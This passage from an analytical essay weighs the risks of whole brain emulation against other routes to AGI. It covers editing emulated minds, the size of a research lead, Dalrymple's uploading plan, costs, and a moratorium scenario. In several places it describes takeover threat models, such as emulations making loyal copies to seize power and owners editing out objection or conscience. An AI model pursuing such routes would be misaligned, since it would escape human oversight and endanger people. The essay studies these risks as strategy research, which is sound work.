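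The amount of money matters too. Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars. If the memo's formula still held for a $10 billion programme, AGI would come about 11 weeks earlier. But such a programme would be larger than several years of existing research, so this estimate may be much too high or too low. A small grant for brain mapping therefore looks much less worrying than a large, successful effort to discover how neurons learn.

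The danger also depends on whether current AI methods keep improving. Byrnes expected language models to plateau before they could transform the world, which would leave more time for brain-inspired AI to overtake them. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which makes a plateau look less likely. If existing methods reach AGI soon, findings from emulation research will come too late to affect its arrival much. Spillover remains a serious concern if those methods stall on a problem that the brain has solved.

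### Editing emulated minds

System-level understanding would also let engineers modify emulations rather than only copy and pause them. They could edit an emulation's motives, improve its memory or replace parts of its brain with software that needs less computation.

Owners of brain emulations could make some changes without understanding how the brain works. Salamon and Shulman compare the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that programmers struggle to alter one part without disturbing others. But evolution improved brains by trial and error, and owners could do the same. They could test random changes on copies, keep any version that improved, and copy it onto all their computers.

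Hardware can therefore partly substitute for understanding. If one random change in a thousand is useful and each takes a month to test at human speed, an owner with 2,000 emulations could test 24,000 changes a year and find 24 useful ones. An owner with a million emulations could find 12,000, but only by making almost 12 million versions that were no better or were damaged. If there is a large hardware overhang, starting without system-level understanding gives less protection against editing and could make the editing much crueller.

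Understanding the brain better would help engineers make fewer mistakes, but also give them more power over the minds they changed. An owner would no longer need to find an unusually loyal person to emulate, because engineers could strengthen obedience directly. Engineers might also remove boredom, grief or concern for other people if this made an emulation work harder. At the 2019 workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, worried that emulations might gain an advantage by losing part of their humanity. Competition could then reward owners who removed more of it.

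Well-meant changes could go wrong too. Salamon and Shulman warn that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Bostrom notes that knowing what a person can do is not enough to predict how that person will respond to enhancement. The memo points out that some antidepressants change how people process emotions, and that a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. Making somebody much more intelligent would be a far larger change than either of these.

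Engineers might also use their understanding to reduce the computing power that emulations need. One method is distillation, in which they would train a smaller neural network to reproduce the activity of an emulation or of one part of its brain. The memo cites an estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOPS could match the brain's cognitive work, about 1/600 of its own central figure for a detailed emulation. If the number of chips fell in proportion, one emulation would need about 33 instead of 20,000. The 40 million chips forecast for the end of 2026 could then run 1.2 million emulations instead of 2,000, which would create a large overhang almost immediately.

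These savings are far from certain. According to the memo, distillation should work better for a person's next few seconds of behaviour than for how their beliefs and memories develop over years. A distilled copy could therefore pass a short test but later develop into a different person. To learn this long-term development, the smaller network might need training data from years of emulated life, which would be expensive and might harm the emulation.

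System-level understanding also has benefits that copying alone does not. Doctors could find the fault in a distressed emulation and repair it instead of deleting it and trying again. Inspectors might detect whether an owner had altered an emulation's loyalties. Emulations could choose to change themselves, and return to a saved version if they disliked the result. These benefits depend on who controls the editing, since the tools that repair an emulation could also make it stop objecting.

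Emulations that nobody can redesign would at least have familiar human strengths and weaknesses. They would not necessarily be safe. Bostrom points out that an imperfect emulation might not preserve the values of the person it copies, and that even a faithful one could be selfish and cruel, as people can be. But the inability to redesign emulations would limit how quickly their owners could turn them into something with no human precedent.

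Without system-level understanding, emulations would probably also be scarcer and more expensive at first, so owners could test fewer changes on them. For emulation itself, this supports Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for scanning brains before neuroscience fully understands them.

This protection might not last long. An emulation would be a far better subject for neuroscience than a living brain, because researchers could record every simulated neuron, restore an earlier state and repeat the experiment with one synapse changed. They might need many years to learn how to redesign a mind if they could run only 20 emulations, but with millions they could run enough experiments in parallel to learn it much sooner.

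## Emulation before or after other forms of AGI

Salamon and Shulman argued for developing emulation before other forms of AGI because emulated researchers could work on AI safety as well as on their own brains. An AGI would change the world to suit its goals, and most possible goals leave no room for people. They compared designing an AGI that would preserve what people value to threading a needle. An emulation would start with a human's values, whether good or bad.

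If ordinary researchers can design an AGI, emulated ones can do it faster, so Salamon and Shulman expect a world with emulations to end up with either AGI or a permanent halt to research. They hope that developing emulations first would make the later move to AGI safer. People already know roughly how humans behave, so they could prepare laws and safeguards before the first emulation ran. Emulations might also take a longer view than ordinary people, since they could live indefinitely. Having lived through one upheaval, they might take the risk of another more seriously.

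Fast emulations would have more subjective time to study each generation of AI. If computing power doubles every two years, an emulation running at five times human speed experiences ten years between doublings, and one running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 2,000 years.

### Stretching a four-year lead

Salamon and Shulman use the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States built about four years before anyone else. If a country had the same lead in emulation and ran its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures before a rival caught up. At five times human speed, the limit the 2026 memo gives for current chips, they would have 20 years.

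Both figures assume that researchers do nothing but think. Some of their work would take just as long however fast they thought, such as waiting for an AI model to finish training. If L is the lead in years, s the running speed and w the share of an ordinary researcher's time that goes on such waiting, the lead is worth

L / (w + (1 − w)/s)

years of research at human speed. The table applies this to a four-year lead.

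| Running speed | No waiting | 1% waiting | 10% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 years | 19 years | 14 years |
| 100 | 400 years | 200 years | 37 years |
| 1,000 | 4,000 years | 360 years | 40 years |

If 10 per cent of research time at human speed is waiting that faster emulations cannot shorten, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed do less than three times as much research as those running at five times. The slower speed therefore weakens the argument less than the drop from 4,000 years to 20 suggests.

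The length of the lead is a bigger problem. In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Shulman discussed leads of about six months or a year. The lead also has to be over everyone who might build AGI by any method. A country four years ahead in emulation gains little if a rival is six months away from building AGI without emulation.

### One dangerous transition or two

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) restates a more basic objection from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: synthetic AGI will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, because the structure of the brain limits what an emulation can become. Humanity must therefore survive the arrival of synthetic AGI at some point. If emulation comes first, humanity faces two dangerous transitions. If synthetic AGI comes first and goes well, emulation adds little risk because something more powerful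 already exists.

Eth sees some merit in this but still prefers emulation first, because emulations could make the second transition much safer. Whether that is enough depends on three probabilities. Let e be the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, a the chance of catastrophe if ordinary people build synthetic AGI, and b the chance if they have emulations to help them. The extra transition lowers the total risk when

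(1 − e) × (1 − b) > 1 − a,

or, rearranged,

b < (a − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose that a, the risk from synthetic AGI if it comes first, is 30 per cent, and e, the risk from the transition to emulations, is 10 per cent. Developing emulations first then lowers the total risk only if it brings the later risk from synthetic AGI below about 22 per cent. If it cuts that risk to 15 per cent, the total over both transitions is 23.5 per cent. If it cuts it only to 25 per cent, the total rises to 32.5 per cent. If e is as large as a, developing emulations first cannot lower the total risk. Catastrophe here includes permanent dictatorship as well as extinction, since Salamon and Shulman count totalitarianism among the states a world might never leave.

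The order of the research milestones affects both e and b. A large hardware overhang makes it possible to run many emulated safety researchers, or very fast ones, which lowers b. It also makes a takeover by copies easier, which raises e. If computing power comes last, e is smaller, but there may be too few emulations to help much. Salamon and Shulman assume "a lot of hardware" for their figure of 4,000 years, so their argument works best when the overhang is large, which is otherwise the most dangerous case.

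### Eth's comparison of three routes

The table sets out how Eth compares the routes to AGI.

| Route | What engineers build | Eth's view of its safety |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic AGI | A system based on algorithms that programmers devise | Engineers must work out how to specify human values and how to make the system follow them |
| Brain-inspired AGI | A system that borrows key features of the brain | The least safe, since it is harder to understand and has no built-in compassion |
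| Emulation | A copy of one person's brain | Perhaps the hardest to understand, but it has that person's values |

Eth plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls as designs become messier, then rises steeply as they resemble a real brain closely enough to have human values. The curve illustrates the argument and is not based on measurements.

Two developments since 2017 complicate this argument. Language models learn from human writing, so synthetic AI can learn a good deal about human values without resembling a brain. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, which could make them more like a simulation of a generic human brain. Eth places such a simulation between brain-inspired AI and emulation, so the first emulations might sit partway up the curve instead of at the top.

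Eth gives several reasons to expect e to be low. A brain tolerates small errors, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial traits. One bad emulation would also be less dangerous than one bad synthetic AGI, because the world already contains billions of human-level minds and none has taken over. This last reason is weak, because an emulation, unlike a person, could make a million loyal copies of itself.

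Eth expects b to be low because people would probably choose intelligent and ethical templates. Fast emulations could also give an AI far more feedback on its behaviour than ordinary people could, and engineers could connect an AI to a virtual brain more easily than to a living one. But Eth accepts that employers might choose templates for profit instead. Hanson expects emulations chosen this way to be unusually careful, patient and law-abiding, which would help, but he also expects fierce competition between firms, which might lead them to skip safety work.

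Eth adds that if a team of brilliant emulations could not build a safe AGI, ordinary people would be even less likely to succeed. That is plausible, but the same team could also build an unsafe AGI sooner. Their help is worth having only if emulations speed up safety research more than AI development.

### Plans to emulate researchers before AGI

By 2023 many researchers expected AGI much sooner than they once had, which left less time to develop emulation first. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting near Oxford at which about thirty researchers considered whether emulation could still arrive before other forms of AGI. The report lists three conditions: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation substantially, and that effort must not create other serious risks.

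Speakers disagreed widely about the timetable. Robert McIntyre of Nectome suggested that researchers could upload a human brain within five years, and that scanning it would take a year and cost less than $100 million. The 2026 cost estimates are 40 to 1,000 times higher. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, had shortened her forecast for dangerous AI from ten years to five. Jacob Cannell argued that emulation would make economic sense only if it cost no more in total than AGI.

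David Dalrymple, known online as "davidad", had a more detailed plan. He thought it might produce human emulations before 2040 with unlimited funding, and later discussed it with Sandberg and Thiergart in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. The plan has four main steps.

1. Grow organoids, which are small clusters of human brain tissue, and record their neurons while they are alive.
2. Preserve the organoids and scan them with expansion microscopy, labelling dozens of the proteins in their cell membranes.
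3. Train a machine-learning system to predict the recorded activity from the scans.
4. Scan a whole human brain and use the trained system to turn the scan into a working model.

Dalrymple concentrates on membranes and on synapses, the tiny gaps between neurons, because people react too quickly for chemicals to drift far through the brain. Fast thinking must therefore depend on synapses and on the electrical signals that membranes carry. He estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that labelling the membrane proteins would delay the project.

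Scanning the brain and spinal cord in ten years would take about 600,000 light-sheet microscopes, which image one thin layer at a time. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion. Swelling the tissue 11-fold in every direction expands it from 1,400 cubic centimetres to about 1.9 cubic metres. Each microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the scan takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.

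X-rays from particle accelerators might be able to scan a whole brain for about $3 billion, but they can distinguish very few protein labels. They would be enough only if researchers could predict a cell's proteins from its shape. To test whether they can, researchers would first have to label the proteins in samples from every part of the brain.

### Would uploaded researchers be able to help?

Dalrymple himself doubts they would help enough. He wrote in the comments on the discussion that any uploading process he knew of would probably produce minds that could not learn or form memories, and that he was no longer pursuing the idea.

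Other commenters argued about what such a mind could do. One imagined uploading a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad just before the exam, and guessed that the emulation would still do well. Another, who like Steven Byrnes was sceptical of uploading without understanding the brain, replied that the medallist's real achievement was the months of learning beforehand. An emulated physicist who could not learn would still know a lot of physics but could not write a groundbreaking new paper.

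The exam example is also less convincing now that AI can pass the same test. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, so an emulation without long-term memory would have to be useful for something else.

Some researchers think people could solve hard problems by splitting them into many short tasks, an idea called factored cognition. Dalrymple suggested that, if this works, thousands of emulations could each do a small piece of AI safety research without remembering the rest. Nobody has shown that this research can be divided that way.

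Commenters also disagreed about how much extra thinking time would help. One guessed that a community of ordinary safety researchers could solve the problem in a hundred years. Another expected them to settle on a plausible but wrong answer at the end of the century and get everyone killed. A third pointed out that a correct answer wouldn't help if AI companies ignored it.

One critic doubted that many suitable people would volunteer for a process that kills them, and feared that those who did might be fanatics. Others compared volunteers to astronauts, or to the climbers who kept attempting Nanga Parbat after 31 people had died there. People close to death might also volunteer, though the project would need people with the right skills.

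Cheaper plans avoid modelling every neuron. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, describes several "lo-fi" proposals from a second meeting, in Berkeley. Catalin Mitelut of New York University planned to record the brain activity and behaviour of rodents, then use the methods behind language models to predict both. Such a project needs less money and less biology, but participants in the discussion of Dalrymple's plan warned that a system that only imitates recorded activity might behave quite differently in a new situation. A working group in Berkeley hoped for emulations that were "aligned by default", meaning that they would have human values without special training. Emulations made with the cheaper methods, which are the most likely to be ready before other forms of AGI, are the least likely to have this property.

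### Why other AGI will probably come first

AI has improved far faster than brain emulation since those workshops. A commenter on Dalrymple's plan noted that GPT-4 could not solve Olympiad problems in 2023, yet AI reached gold-medal standard less than two years later. AI still falls short of full human ability, but that gap is much smaller than the gap between a virtual fly that cannot learn and an emulated person.

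Forecasts suggest that AGI will probably come before whole brain emulation. The 2026 memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably by 2031–2036. Schons puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, and the median date in Sandberg's simulation was 2064. Spending on the scale of AI investment could bring emulation forward, but the memo considers that unlikely before AGI. Emulation could still come first if AI progress stalled, or if governments stopped AI development for decades.

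### Emulation after AGI

Salamon and Shulman also mentioned a mixed order, in which people use a limited AGI to develop emulation, and emulations then help develop more powerful AI. Emulation could then still arrive before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), but only if there is enough time between the limited AGI and superintelligence.

The memo estimates that emulation would take roughly six months after AGI arrives, at best. That would require computer simulations to replace most experiments on neurons, every step to work the first time, and about $10 billion of equipment for the final scan. It would more likely take over a year. The memo's figures for finding the rules by which neurons change, testing the method on mice and scanning a person add up to 7 to 20 months, and a cautious project might also test the method on monkeys.

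Greater intelligence would not remove the physical work of scanning a brain, which technicians or robots would have to cut into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. Preparing and imaging a block takes four to five days, mostly because the chemicals need time to soak in and set. A project could process many blocks at once, but it would need about 16,000 microscopes to finish the scan in a year, or 64,000 to finish in three months. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds a year. According to the memo, even a superintelligence probably could not avoid this work by scanning a living brain, because no known method could extract petabytes of fine detail without damaging the tissue.

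Checking an emulation also takes time. Confirming that it stays sane for a year requires running it through a year of its own time, which takes more than ten weeks at five times human speed.

AGI could therefore make scanning the last milestone. It would speed up the analysis behind neural modelling, and the chips that ran AI could run emulations too. The memo also suggests that people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in the rules their neurons follow. If so, researchers would have to solve neural modelling only once but scan every new person. With 64,000 microscopes they could scan about four people a year, so after five years there would be only 20 templates, with the dangers of a narrow population. An AGI that ran factories could build more microscopes, which might limit this shortage to the first few years.

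### Cost and trust

Emulations that arrive after AGI would have to compete with it. On current hardware, one emulation would need 20,000 chips, cost about $40,000 an hour, and do one to five hours of human work in that time. The equivalent of one hour of human work would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

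Cheaper hardware would probably not be enough to make emulations competitive with AI. If costs halved every two years, $8,000 would fall to $200 in about 11 years, but AI would get cheaper too. If AI stayed cheaper than emulations, employers would have little reason to copy emulations by the million, and AI would push down human wages before emulations could. A government that wanted loyal soldiers or officials might still pay for emulations.

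The memo also disputes that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI. Developers can see more of what happens inside an AI model than inside a person, and they can test the model far more thoroughly. A small mistake in the neural model might leave an emulation "effectively drunk or insane", and even a perfect copy would face circumstances no human has experienced. The memo also argues that emulations are hardly needed as a source of human values, because researchers can question living people, and language models have already learnt a great deal from human writing.

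*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes most research towards emulation, but argues that a faithful emulation would be an "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI" and that, given the danger of other AGI, running it would probably be worth the risk. In the discussion of Dalrymple's plan, one participant said that people can usually recognise when a human mind is going wrong. Researchers could also check whether an emulation's responses had the same causes as those of a living brain.

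Both replies depend on the emulation being accurate, which the memo doubts. But being able to look inside an AI model does not by itself make it safe. According to the Foresight Institute, Thiergart worried in 2023 that leading laboratories' plans for aligning AI lacked adequate safeguards.

### Emulation during a moratorium on AI

The memo concludes that emulations would matter mainly if governments agreed to a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI. Otherwise, better AI would probably overtake emulations before they could do much. During a moratorium, trusted people could run as emulations and work on AI safety without competition from newer systems.

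The moratorium would have to last until the emulations were ready. If it has the same chance of collapsing every month and lasts m years on average, the chance that it survives for T years is

e^(−T/m),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The table compares moratoriums that begin after AGI exists, when emulation might take one or two years, with one that begins before, when it might take 20.

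| Average length of moratorium | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 2 years | Lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | 14% | Almost zero |
| 5 years | 82% | 67% | 2% |
| 20 years | 95% | 90% | 37% |

A moratorium that starts before AGI is safer in itself, but it would have to last for decades to give researchers time to develop emulation. One that starts after AGI needs to last only a year or two, but governments would have to stop companies from improving a technology that already worked.

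The memo uses the moratorium scenario to estimate the value of funding emulation research now. It gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that politics would allow a moratorium, which makes 1 per cent for both. In that world, it assumes that getting emulations in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Spending $100 million before AGI might bring emulation forward by 0.3 months, which would raise the chance of its arriving in time by about 0.3 percentage points. The expected reduction in risk is

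0.01 × 0.10 × 0.003 = 0.000003,

or three in a million.

The result depends heavily on the two 10 per cent guesses. If both were 50 per cent, the benefit would be 25 times larger. The estimate also leaves out any benefits emulation research might have outside the transition to AGI. Schons argues that emulations would let scientists experiment on a brain as freely as on any computer model while keeping the realism of actual neural systems. This could help them study disease and consciousness whichever kind of AGI came first.

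Emulations might also make a moratorium easier to keep by doing some of the work that people would otherwise want more advanced AI to do. At $8,000 an hour, they would be too expensive to do much of it, so this benefit would depend on cheaper hardware.

A moratorium could itself create a hardware overhang by leaving some AI chips idle. The memo's figures rest on a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. If a tenth of them were idle when the first scan was ready, they could run 500 copies of the person scanned. Governments would therefore need to agree before the scan on whom to scan and who would control the copies.
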